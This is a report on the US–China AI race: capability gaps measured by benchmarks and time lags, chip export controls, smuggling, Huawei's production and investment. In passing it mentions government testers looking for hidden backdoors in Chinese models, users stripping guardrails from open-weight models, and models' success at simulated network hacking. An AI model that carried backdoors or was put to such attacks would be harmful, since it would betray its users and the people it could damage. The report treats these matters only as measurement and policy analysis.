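# Does the United States lead China in AI, and do Chinese developers face weaker guardrails?

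## The argument, the two countries and their AI companies

The United States and China produce most of the world's advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Stanford University's AI Index counted 40 notable American models in 2024, 15 Chinese and three European, according to Fox Business' *China closes gap in AI model development*. The best known are general-purpose models, which write text and code, answer questions and increasingly carry out long tasks with little supervision. The most capable at any given time are called frontier models. The US government treats a lead in frontier models as a source of military and economic power, and Chinese leaders have called for faster development and technological self-reliance. Both governments have also expressed fears about AI. China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned in September 2026 of AI-assisted hacking and faked videos that spread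 political rumors, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026).

From this rivalry comes a common argument about rules. America is ahead, it runs, but Chinese companies work under fewer restraints; restraint costs time; so each country will shed restraints to keep up with the other. The usual word for such a restraint is "guardrail", and people use it for a law, for the enforcement of a law, for a company's own safety practice and for a model's refusal to help with something dangerous. Set out as premises, the argument is this:

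1. The United States leads China in AI.
2. Chinese developers face weaker guardrails on ethics and data than American developers do.
3. Weaker guardrails make development faster.
4. Each side answers the other by lowering its own guardrails.

If all four hold, safeguards in both countries fall to the level of the laxest competitor. In this race to the bottom, competitors lower their safeguards because their rivals do, or because they expect their rivals to.

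### How officials and companies have put it

President Donald Trump made nearly the whole argument in a speech in Washington on July 23, 2025, transcribed in Rev's *Trump AI Action Plan*. He said American companies could not pay for every book and article that their models learn from because "China's not doing it". He also said that the United States was "leading China very substantially", but that its companies had to be able to "play by the same set of rules".

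OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had sent the White House a fuller version of this argument four months earlier. In its letter, Lehane (2025), the company's vice president for global affairs, described the American lead as "not wide" and narrowing. He argued that China gains from two kinds of arbitrage, because laws passed by individual American states are easier to enforce against American companies than against Chinese ones, and because Chinese developers can train on copyrighted works that American developers may have to leave out. If only the Chinese side has free use of such data, he wrote, "the race for AI is effectively over" (reproduced in ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *OpenAI comment to White House Office of Science & Technology Policy*, 2025). Both Trump and OpenAI wanted lighter rules at home in response to lighter rules abroad, as premise 4 describes.

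The reasoning is older than today's models. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told the US Senate in 2018 that restricting American work on facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead, as Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, said in 2021 that "China is not busy stopping things because of regulation". *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* (2023), an article in *Foreign Affairs* by the policy researcher Helen Toner, quoted the remark in order to dispute it. Chinese language models lagged behind and leaned heavily on American research, by CSET's summary of the article, and the fear that regulation would hand China the lead was overblown. (CSET is Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, where Toner worked.)

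Some who accept most of the premises want more safeguards. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called in September 2026 for the industry to slow down, but argued that democracies can slow only by as much as their companies lead. For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Trump disagreed with Amodei in a reply the day after the call, saying that the United States was ahead and should stay ahead "because whoever wins AI wins", as Superville and Tang (2026) reported in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*.

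Abiri (2025), a law professor at Peking University, rejects the reasoning as a whole in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win, and argues that this belief depends on three false assumptions: that a lead won by deregulating will last, that regulation slows developers a great deal, and that the extra speed adds more to national security than the lost oversight takes away.

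The premises also fit together less well than they seem to. If China has weaker guardrails and weaker guardrails speed up development, one might expect China to lead. A defender of the argument can answer that China is gaining on the United States and that a chip shortage holds it back. Premise 4 can hold even if premise 2 is false, because American officials who merely believe that Chinese developers work without restraint have the same motive to cut rules at home.

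For that reason, it matters where the belief comes from. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese dash for superintelligence "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". His claim is about superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. China does want to lead in AI more broadly, as its published policy shows.

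### The companies

Four American developers come up most often. OpenAI makes the GPT models that run ChatGPT. Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI researchers, makes Claude. Google makes Gemini, and xAI, founded by Elon Musk and now part of the rocket company SpaceX, makes Grok.

The three younger Chinese companies that have drawn the most attention abroad are DeepSeek, whose models share its name; Moonshot, a Beijing startup that makes Kimi; and Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, which makes GLM. They compete with three internet companies that were already large long before they made chatbots. Alibaba, the online retailer, makes Qwen. Tencent, which owns the messaging service WeChat, makes the Hy models, and ByteDance, which created TikTok, makes Doubao.

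### How developers train, release and compare models

A model of this kind is a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, and the arithmetic that turns an input into an output. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi K3, the world's largest open-weight AI model*. The weights start out random. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, the developer runs enormous quantities of text through the model, which predicts each next fragment of a word from the text before it. After each batch of predictions, software measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. After many repetitions, the model can plausibly continue almost any text and has learned a good deal of grammar, fact and reasoning.

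After pre-training, the model is still a poor assistant. Post-training, the second stage, teaches it to reason through problems, use tools and follow instructions. The developer shows it worked examples, rates its answers, or sets it tasks with checkable results, such as programming problems, and reinforces whatever succeeds. The model also learns to refuse requests at this stage. Qian cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training took about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing in early 2024 and would take 55% by late 2026, while pre-training's share would fall from 67% to 7%. This shift matters for the data half of premise 2 because loose rules on collecting raw text or personal records help mainly with pre-training.

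A developer can also train its model on the outputs of another developer's model, a shortcut called distillation. Laboratories everywhere do some of it. According to The Straits Times' *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (2026), the US government accuses Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba, of distilling American models without permission and on an "industrial scale", and Beijing calls the accusation unfounded.

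The leading American companies mostly keep their models' weights private. Users reach these closed models over the internet, so the company can filter traffic, block an abusive customer or withdraw the model. Many Chinese developers instead release open-weight models, which anyone with enough hardware can download, run privately and alter. The developer cannot recall a downloaded model, and users can strip out its guardrails, including any propaganda that the Chinese government requires, as Semafor's *It's time to learn to live with open-source AI* points out. An open release therefore weakens one type of guardrail whatever the law says. This national pattern may be changing, though. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes Beijing as moving toward requiring the most capable Chinese models to stay closed.

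People compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 known weaknesses in the software engine of the Chrome browser and records how far the model gets toward full control of the target, as The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* explains. Some groups combine many benchmarks into one number, such as the Intelligence Index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from the research group Epoch AI.

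Such scores can overstate a model's ability. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told Fox Business that they are like college entrance exams, which partly measure how well a student has prepared for that exam. Semafor compares benchmarks to take-home tests, on which cheating is easy. Many of the coding results that made Kimi K3 famous came from Moonshot's own presentation. Rankings also change quickly. Artificial Analysis placed Kimi K3 third in the world in July 2026, but by mid-September it stood ninth.

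### Chips and export controls

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialized chips running together for weeks or months. The American company Nvidia designs the leading chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. This gives the US government some control over who can buy them. Since October 2022, exporters have needed a US license to send the most advanced AI chips to any user in China, civilian or military, according to a correction note from the podcast Your Undivided Attention. The controls also cover chipmaking machinery. The government has discretion over licenses, and in 2025 the Trump administration let Nvidia back into the Chinese market.

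Chinese companies have ways around the American chip restrictions. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer with helping to send restricted Nvidia chips to China, and the defendant has pleaded not guilty. Chinese companies can also rent computing power in third countries. The Straits Times reports that after Moonshot released Kimi K3, a White House official accused the company of obtaining Nvidia chips illegally and using them remotely through Thailand. Moonshot has not responded, and the Chinese government has objected.

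Export controls hold back a rival without limiting how a country's own developers build or release models, so they are not guardrails in the sense of premise 2. They still complicate the argument, because a Chinese company may trail for lack of chips even if the rules it faces are lax, and it may catch up by using chips more efficiently. The technology executive Alvin Graylin told DW in *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) that the controls had made Chinese laboratories more creative and efficient.

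### Two government testers

Two government bodies do much of the outside testing of Chinese models. One is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the US Commerce Department. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and tests models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or chemical weapons. By November 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but its published tests carry the old name.

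CAISI is also part of the US government, and so belongs to one of the two competitors. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists its tasks, which include assessing "adversary" systems, looking for hidden backdoors in them and ensuring American dominance of international standards. A finding that Chinese models are backward or risky suits those aims. That is a reason to look at what CAISI chose to measure, though it does not make the measurements wrong. For example, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* puts DeepSeek behind American models on both cost and performance, whereas ABC News describes DeepSeek's R1 as more cost-effective than similar American models.

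Its British counterpart is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The institute is not neutral either, since Britain is a close American ally, but securing American dominance is not part of its mandate. The two bodies sometimes work together, as in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

### From the 2017 plan to December 2026

- 2017: China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published its New Generation AI Development Plan, with the goal of making China a world leader in AI by 2030. Transformer dates American fears of losing an AI race from this plan.
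- October 2022: The administration of President Joe Biden imposed the chip controls, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.
- January 2025: DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons step by step, and stock markets around the world fell. On the day of the release Trump, newly back in office, revoked Biden's executive order on AI.
- July 2026: Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models on popular benchmarks, and soon afterwards The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reported that the weights were online.

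Moonshot followed in October 2026 with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, expected it to become the world's strongest open-weight model once the weights came out in November. Alibaba has kept the more powerful version of its newest model closed. As of December 2026, American companies still have the most capable models, and most estimates put their lead at some months.

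The two governments have begun to talk about AI safety, with few results so far. Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in November at a summit of Pacific Rim leaders in Shenzhen. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that China's official account of the meeting included one line on the subject, about cooperating against security risks and keeping AI under human control. Trump told reporters that the two had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details.

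## Which country has the more capable models, and by how much

As of December 2026, the United States probably leads China by three to eight months, depending on the task, the Chinese model and the method of counting. In the sense of premise 1, a country has a capability lead if its best model outperforms the other country's best model on the same tasks.

People usually express that lead in one of three ways. A percentage gap on a leaderboard is meant to show how much better one model is than another. A gap in points on an index shows how much more likely the better model is to succeed at a task. A lag in months shows how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. The same two models can look nearly level on one measure and far apart on another.

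### A 2.7% gap on a leaderboard

Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 put the best American model 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one. The scores came from Arena, a website where people enter a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings, much as chess federations rate players from game results. The American model was rated 1,503 and the Chinese model 1,464, a difference of 39 points, or 2.7% of the Chinese model's rating.

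That percentage means very little, because the scale has no true zero and only differences between ratings matter. If Arena added 1,000 to every score, the models would compare exactly as before, but the same 39 points would come to 1.6%.

Under the standard Elo formula, which is also used for chess ratings, a side with a 39-point lead wins with probability 1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)), or about 0.56. Voters would therefore prefer the American model's answer in about 56 of every 100 comparisons, leaving ties aside. This is a small edge, and it measures voters' preferences. If both models answer an ordinary request well, style or chance may decide the vote, and the results may not reveal a large difference on harder work.

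In July 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 became the first Chinese model to top Arena's coding leaderboard, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. A week after Kimi K3's release, American and British government testers reported that it was far behind the best American models at hacking.

### Points on an index

CAISI and Epoch AI both borrow a method from school examinations called item response theory. Suppose that students sit exams with some questions in common. From the pattern of right and wrong answers, a statistician can estimate both how able each student is and how hard each question is. CAISI treats models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

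p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ))).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. Software then searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit the recorded results. Finally CAISI stretches the scale so that 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. (The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure.)

CAISI (2026) scored DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260. That 460-point gap multiplies the odds of solving a task by about 14, which can make a very large difference on hard tasks and almost none on easy ones. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves 95% of the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed 99.6% of the time, a difference few people would notice.

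Epoch's index, the ECI, uses the same idea, but with each model's overall score on each benchmark instead of single tasks. It also estimates how sharply each benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Epoch sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The ECI has no true zero either, so percentages of it are as meaningless as percentages of an Arena rating. In the scores Epoch used for a September 2026 analysis, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came first with 162.5. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3, scored 157.3, about five points lower.

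Gaps measured in points are hard to compare over time because the tests change. A report by Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, put the best open-weight model three points behind the leader on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, using data up to September 1, 2026. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* notes that Artificial Analysis has since changed the tests in the index. By early December, Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). New American models and the new tests presumably each account for part of the increase.

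SemiAnalysis argued in August 2026 that using a single set of benchmarks to compare models from different eras is misleading. It instead tested models on benchmarks suited to their own time and set the best result of each era to 100. On that scale, DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1 in December 2024, and OpenAI's older GPT-4o scored 95.5.

### The lag in months

A lag in months is easier to understand and to use in policy arguments. The longest series comes from Epoch AI. For each day, Epoch takes the best Chinese model's ECI score and counts the time since the leading American model was last no more than one point above it. From 2023 to December 2025, when the data end, the lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. The longest gap ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model first matched GPT-4, 14 months after OpenAI released it. Every frontier model in those years was American, and the same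 is true in Epoch's newer scores, which run to August 2026.

For 2026 there are several estimates of overall ability:

- May: CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. The model performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released the previous August.
- July: CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, released in June, matched GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. That is a lag of six months.
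- July: The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, guessed that Kimi K3 was at least four months behind and more likely six.
- September: Mozilla put the gap between open and closed models at about 4.4 months. It used data from METR, a research nonprofit that measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time.
- December: Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the best closed models, or about three months.

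The estimates fall through the year, but they come from different methods and different models, so they do not form a trend. Epoch's scores allow a cleaner comparison. In April, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 149.2, between OpenAI's o3-pro and GPT-5, which puts it 8.5 to 10.5 months behind. In July, Kimi K3 scored between GPT-5.3 Codex, released in February, and GPT-5.4 Pro, released in March, which puts it 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. On this index, the best new Chinese models got closer to the frontier between April and July.

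Even so, the margin of error is wide. Epoch's 90% interval for Kimi K3 runs from 154.7 to 159.7 points, which puts the lag anywhere from about three to about eight months if the American scores are held fixed. Mowshowitz also noted that an early, unofficial ECI score for Kimi K3 lay exactly on the existing Chinese trend line. The model was a large step for Moonshot, but it did not show that Chinese progress overall had sped up.

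### The lag in hacking ability

Government testers pay special attention to cybersecurity because the lag between frontier and open-weight models may determine how long defenders have to prepare. In July 2026, British AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported a lag of four to seven months. On 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On a simulated company network called The Last Ones, where an attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI had previously measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released from January to September 2025.

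Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but fell well short of the strongest American models. In the joint British and American test that NIST published, it reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. On ExploitBench, a set of 41 Chrome weaknesses, Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing on the target, the most serious outcome. The best American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41. The testers ran only some of their usual tests and estimated the model's overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone, so that estimate has a large margin of error.

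In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found a lag of six to seven months on a cybersecurity version of Epoch's index, where Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the top open-weight model. Epoch and the British institute used different tasks, so this does not prove that the gap had widened since the British test. But the institute had warned that its result was weak evidence of whether open models would repeat the large jump in hacking ability that two American models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April. The narrowing of 2025 and early 2026 may not have continued.

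### How the counting rule changes the answer

The same scores can give quite different estimates of the lag. Epoch AI compared the best open-weight models with the best closed ones from January to May 2026 and found an average gap of 8 ECI points, or four months. The frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. At that pace, an 8-point gain takes almost seven months.

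Most of the difference comes from the rule for deciding when one model has caught up with another. ECI scores are estimates, so Epoch recalculated them many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. It counted an open model as having caught up if the model beat the older closed one in at least 5% of those recalculations. This rule is generous because a model that is probably still slightly worse can pass. When Epoch instead required the open model's central score to be higher, the lag grew from four months to six. The frontier also rises in uneven jumps, so dividing the gap in points by the average rate of progress gives only a rough estimate of the lag.

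Before reasoning models, the frontier rose by only 6 points a year, so a gap of seven points meant a lag of 14 months. At today's pace, the same gap means a lag of six months. A follower can therefore cut its lag in months by more than half without coming any closer in ability. Mowshowitz said of Kimi K3 that the lag covers fewer months than it used to, but more happens in each month. The lag in months is the better guide to how soon China will have today's American capabilities, while the gap in points is the better guide to which country would win a contest held today. Results on the tasks that the contest would involve would be a better guide still.

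The measured lag also depends on the day chosen. It is shortest when the trailing side releases a new model and grows each day until its next release, so a release-day figure, such as the six months for GLM-5.2, tends to be lower than an average over all days.

Finally, several of these estimates compare open models with closed ones, not Chinese models with American ones. Epoch found that the two gaps are very similar, because nearly all leading Chinese models have been open-weight and the leading American models are closed. But Alibaba has generally kept its strongest models, the Qwen Max line, closed, and in May 2026 Qwen3.7-Max had a higher ECI score than any open-weight model. Some American models are also open-weight. Raschka put one of them, Amazon's Ergo, 177 days behind the frontier, almost twice as far as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

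### Level in school mathematics, far apart in software

An average over many tests hides where the lead lies. These are some of CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 and three American models, in percent:

| Test | Public or private | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMT 2025 (school mathematics) | public | 97.8 | 95.7 | 98.7 | 95.0 |
| OTIS AIME 2025 (school mathematics) | public | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
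| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | public | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing software) | public | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| ExploitBench (attacking software) | public | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| PortBench (rewriting software) | private | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |

The Chinese model is level with the American ones on advanced high-school mathematics, and it beats Opus 4.8 on both tests in the table. On PortBench, which CAISI built and has not published, it gets little more than half of GPT-5.5's score. In that test, the model must rewrite a working command-line program in another programming language, and it earns credit for each hidden check the new version passes.

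One explanation is that the mathematics tests have become too easy. When every model gets nearly everything right, the scores cannot separate them, as the formula for CAISI's scale predicts. Another is that developers have tuned their models to the public tests, on purpose or not, which they could not do for a private one. Both are probably true, but the gap is also wide on ExploitBench, which is public, so tuning to public tests cannot be the whole explanation. Chinese models seem to fall furthest behind on long, difficult tasks with many steps.

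CAISI had found a similar pattern in 2025, when it evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. The Chinese model scored 93.1% on SMT 2025, and GPT-5 scored 91.8%. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, the Chinese model scored 40.0% and GPT-5 scored 73.5%.

Disputes over Chinese companies' claims also stem from the choice of test. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which would make it one or two months behind. This claim has outside support on Terminal-Bench, a public test of command-line work. Tom's Hardware reports that GLM-5.2 came within a point of Opus 4.7 and about four points behind Opus 4.8 when all the models ran in the same software. On PortBench, however, CAISI measured GLM-5.2 well below the older Opus 4.6.

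### Reasons to think the lead is smaller

CAISI is part of the US government, and critics can question how it weighted its tests. Its DeepSeek V4 evaluation gave equal weight to five subjects, including hacking and software engineering, and more weight on mathematics would have made the gap smaller. But CAISI fixed its list of benchmarks in advance, so it could not choose them after seeing where DeepSeek did badly. It also reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less to run than the nearest comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

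Other testers mostly agree with CAISI. Epoch's index places DeepSeek V4 Pro just below GPT-5, the model CAISI judged to be its equal. Epoch's scores imply that GLM-5.2 lags by about seven to eight months, slightly longer than CAISI's estimate of six. In cybersecurity, CAISI and the British institute both found GLM-5.2 comparable to Claude Opus 4.6. These groups are all American or British and share some methods and benchmarks, but their agreement makes it hard to attribute the lead to bias at CAISI.

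Chinese models may also score lower in tests than they could. A model's score depends on its instructions, the software around it and how much text it may produce while working, so someone who knows the model well can often get a higher score. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers with Z.ai's recommended settings. It also used Z.ai's special prompt for the mathematics tests, and without that prompt the scores were 5–10% lower. To check its set-up, it reproduced some of Z.ai's published results. The British institute made no special effort to tune the open models and conceded that it had probably underestimated them slightly. Allowing for this shrinks the American lead, though apparently not by much.

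CAISI tested the abilities of the American models without the outer safety filters that the public encounters. That is the right way to measure what American companies can build, but a customer who needs help with security research, for example, may find that a filtered American model refuses some of the work. For that customer, the American lead is smaller in practice than in CAISI's tests.

### Reasons to think the lead is larger

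American and Chinese developers can both tune their models to benchmarks using leaked questions or similar ones, which skews the comparison if one side does it more. Epoch suspects that developers of open-weight models tune harder to public benchmarks, because these models tend to do worse on private ones. It warns that its estimate of four months may therefore be too low.

DeepSeek V4 Pro shows how large the effect might be. The model was about two months behind on the benchmarks that DeepSeek selected and reported, but eight months behind on CAISI's suite. Two of CAISI's nine benchmarks were private, PortBench and a restricted set of visual puzzles called ARC-AGI-2. DeepSeek's model solved 46% of those puzzles, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 63% and GPT-5.5 solved 79%. Not all of the six-month difference comes from leaked questions, because CAISI also used some harder public tests that DeepSeek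 had left out. Still, the difference is much bigger than any correction for poor tuning in the tests. In September 2026, Epoch ran another check with its own benchmark, which asks models about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, and open-weight models also trailed there by about seven months.

All these figures leave out models that companies keep private. Epoch scores only models with enough public results, and it notes that the leading closed developers sometimes hold back their best work for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic at first gave only to selected users, has no score in Epoch's September data, although it beat GPT-5.5 on PortBench and ExploitBench. If American companies hold back more than Chinese ones, the true lead is larger than the public one. Chinese developers may also have unreleased models, but outsiders can't make the comparison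 without scores for them.

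## Computing power, money, talent and adoption: other ways to lead

People judge which country leads in AI by its chips, investment or number of users, as well as by test scores. In *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, written for the research firm Rhodium Group, Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) divided the competition into eight layers. They judged China dominant in critical raw materials and connected devices, and ahead in energy. They judged the "G7+", a bloc that includes the United States, dominant in semiconductors, cloud infrastructure and digital applications, and slightly ahead in connectivity. They rated the two sides equal on AI models, which is more favorable to China than most of the test results support.

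An advantage in computing power, money, talent or adoption matters for premise 1 if it helps a country build more capable models, and some advantages help far more than others.

### Computing power

The American lead is largest in computing power. About 72% of the AI computing power supplied worldwide since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The American share was 60–63% a year from 2022 to 2024, then rose to about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *America's Stunning AI Advantage*, an investment newsletter that draws on Epoch's data.

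Epoch works out these shares from customs records and estimates of domestic production. Because chips differ greatly in speed, researchers convert them into H100-equivalents by multiplying the number of chips by each chip's speed at 8-bit arithmetic, relative to Nvidia's H100. China received 18% of the world's AI chips by number but less than 10% of the computing power. It bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with the export controls, and these count as only about 224,000 H100-equivalents. This figure may understate the H20's usefulness. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* points out that the unit ignores memory, and that the H20 moves data so quickly that it is arguably better than an H100 at running trained models.

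China's share also depends on which chips count as Chinese. At the end of 2025 Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), while Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned more than 70%. This count leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, tried to include both:

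| Source of China's computing power | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Remote use of chips abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The total is about 14% of the 20 million H100-equivalents that Epoch counted worldwide. A second writer at the newsletter worked backwards from the computing power that Chinese models seem to need and reached almost the same number, but ChinaTalk is confident of its total only to within an order of magnitude. The largest part of the total is also the least certain. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use rented chips in Southeast Asia for large training runs, because sending data that far takes too long. If Moonshot did use chips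 in Thailand, as a White House official alleges, overseas chips may be more useful than ChinaTalk thinks.

### How to count smuggled chips

Smugglers publish no sales figures, so Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the trade from both ends.

At the supply end, Epoch added up the chips in public smuggling allegations from 2024 and 2025, which come to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases make up nearly 90% of them, one involving staff of Super Micro Computer and the other a Singaporean cloud company, Megaspeed. Epoch then reduced the total, because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, and scaled it up to account for undetected smuggling. Its central guess is that investigators detect a quarter of the trade. The resulting median estimate is about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

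On the Chinese side, Epoch multiplied the number of dealers in the country's gray market by the number of chips each sells in a year. For 2024, it assumed 38 to 150 dealers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips. With an allowance for chips that bypass the dealers, this method gives a median estimate of about 700,000 chips.

These inputs are all uncertain, so Epoch ran the calculation many times, each time drawing a random value from each input's plausible range. Combining the results from the two ends gave a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is roughly a third of China's total computing power and 3% of the world's.

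ChinaTalk's figure of 452,000 is well inside that range, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because both estimates build on earlier work by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The detection rate is also close to guesswork, with Epoch allowing for anything from 10% to 80%. Even 1.6 million would be only about 8% of the world's AI computing power. Smuggling on that scale would help Chinese developers a great deal but still leave the United States far ahead.

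### Huawei's chips

China's other way around the controls is to make its own chips, and its largest producer is the telecommunications company Huawei. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, against 5.9 million for Nvidia. Nvidia's chips are also much faster. Measured in H100-equivalents, Huawei's output would be 880,000 and Nvidia's 23 million, which puts Huawei at less than 4% of Nvidia's total. At the extremes of Epoch's uncertainty most favorable to Huawei, that figure would be only 6%.

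Epoch bases this estimate on the supply of memory. An AI chip needs fast memory next to its processor to supply it with data. The best type, high-bandwidth memory, is hard to manufacture, and China makes little of it. Epoch therefore estimated how many chips each source of memory could support: 750,000 with slower memory, 430,000 with older stocks of foreign memory, 240,000 with Chinese high-bandwidth memory and 80,000 with newly smuggled memory. The old stocks should run out this year. If Huawei then had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even on very optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, less than a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

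Sales inside China look much more even. In the first half of 2026, Nvidia had 34% of the Chinese market for AI chips and Huawei had 28%, according to the research firm IDC, cited in The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*. But IDC counted chips regardless of their speed, and both governments restrict what Nvidia can sell there. Huawei shipped 572,000 chips in those six months, so it would have to ship considerably more in the second half to reach Epoch's forecast for the year.

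Huawei's chips are also harder to use. DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on them, could not complete a run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Huawei tries to compensate by linking thousands of chips into one system, which Epoch considers Huawei's most competitive area. So far Huawei's sites are small by American standards. Its data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest data center.

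Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, told TIME that computing power is arguably the biggest single driver of AI progress. But a large advantage in chips produces only a fairly small lead in time. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites a calculation by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that 16 times as much computing power for training should give the United States a lead of about 13 months. Distillation then lets Chinese developers make up roughly half of that lead.

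### Investment and revenue

In 2025 private investors put $285.9 billion into AI in the United States and $12.4 billion into AI in China, according to the Stanford AI Index figures that Heffernan cites. This 23-to-one ratio exaggerates the difference because it leaves out much of the Chinese government's money. According to Rhodium's figures in Bianews' *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026), state funds and related bodies provided about a quarter of direct investment in Chinese AI in 2026. In chips and servers, state-backed investors provided 47% and banks, most of them state-owned, another 14%. Chinese fundraising has also risen sharply, with equity investment in the industry reaching 282 billion yuan, or about $42 billion, by August 21, 2026.

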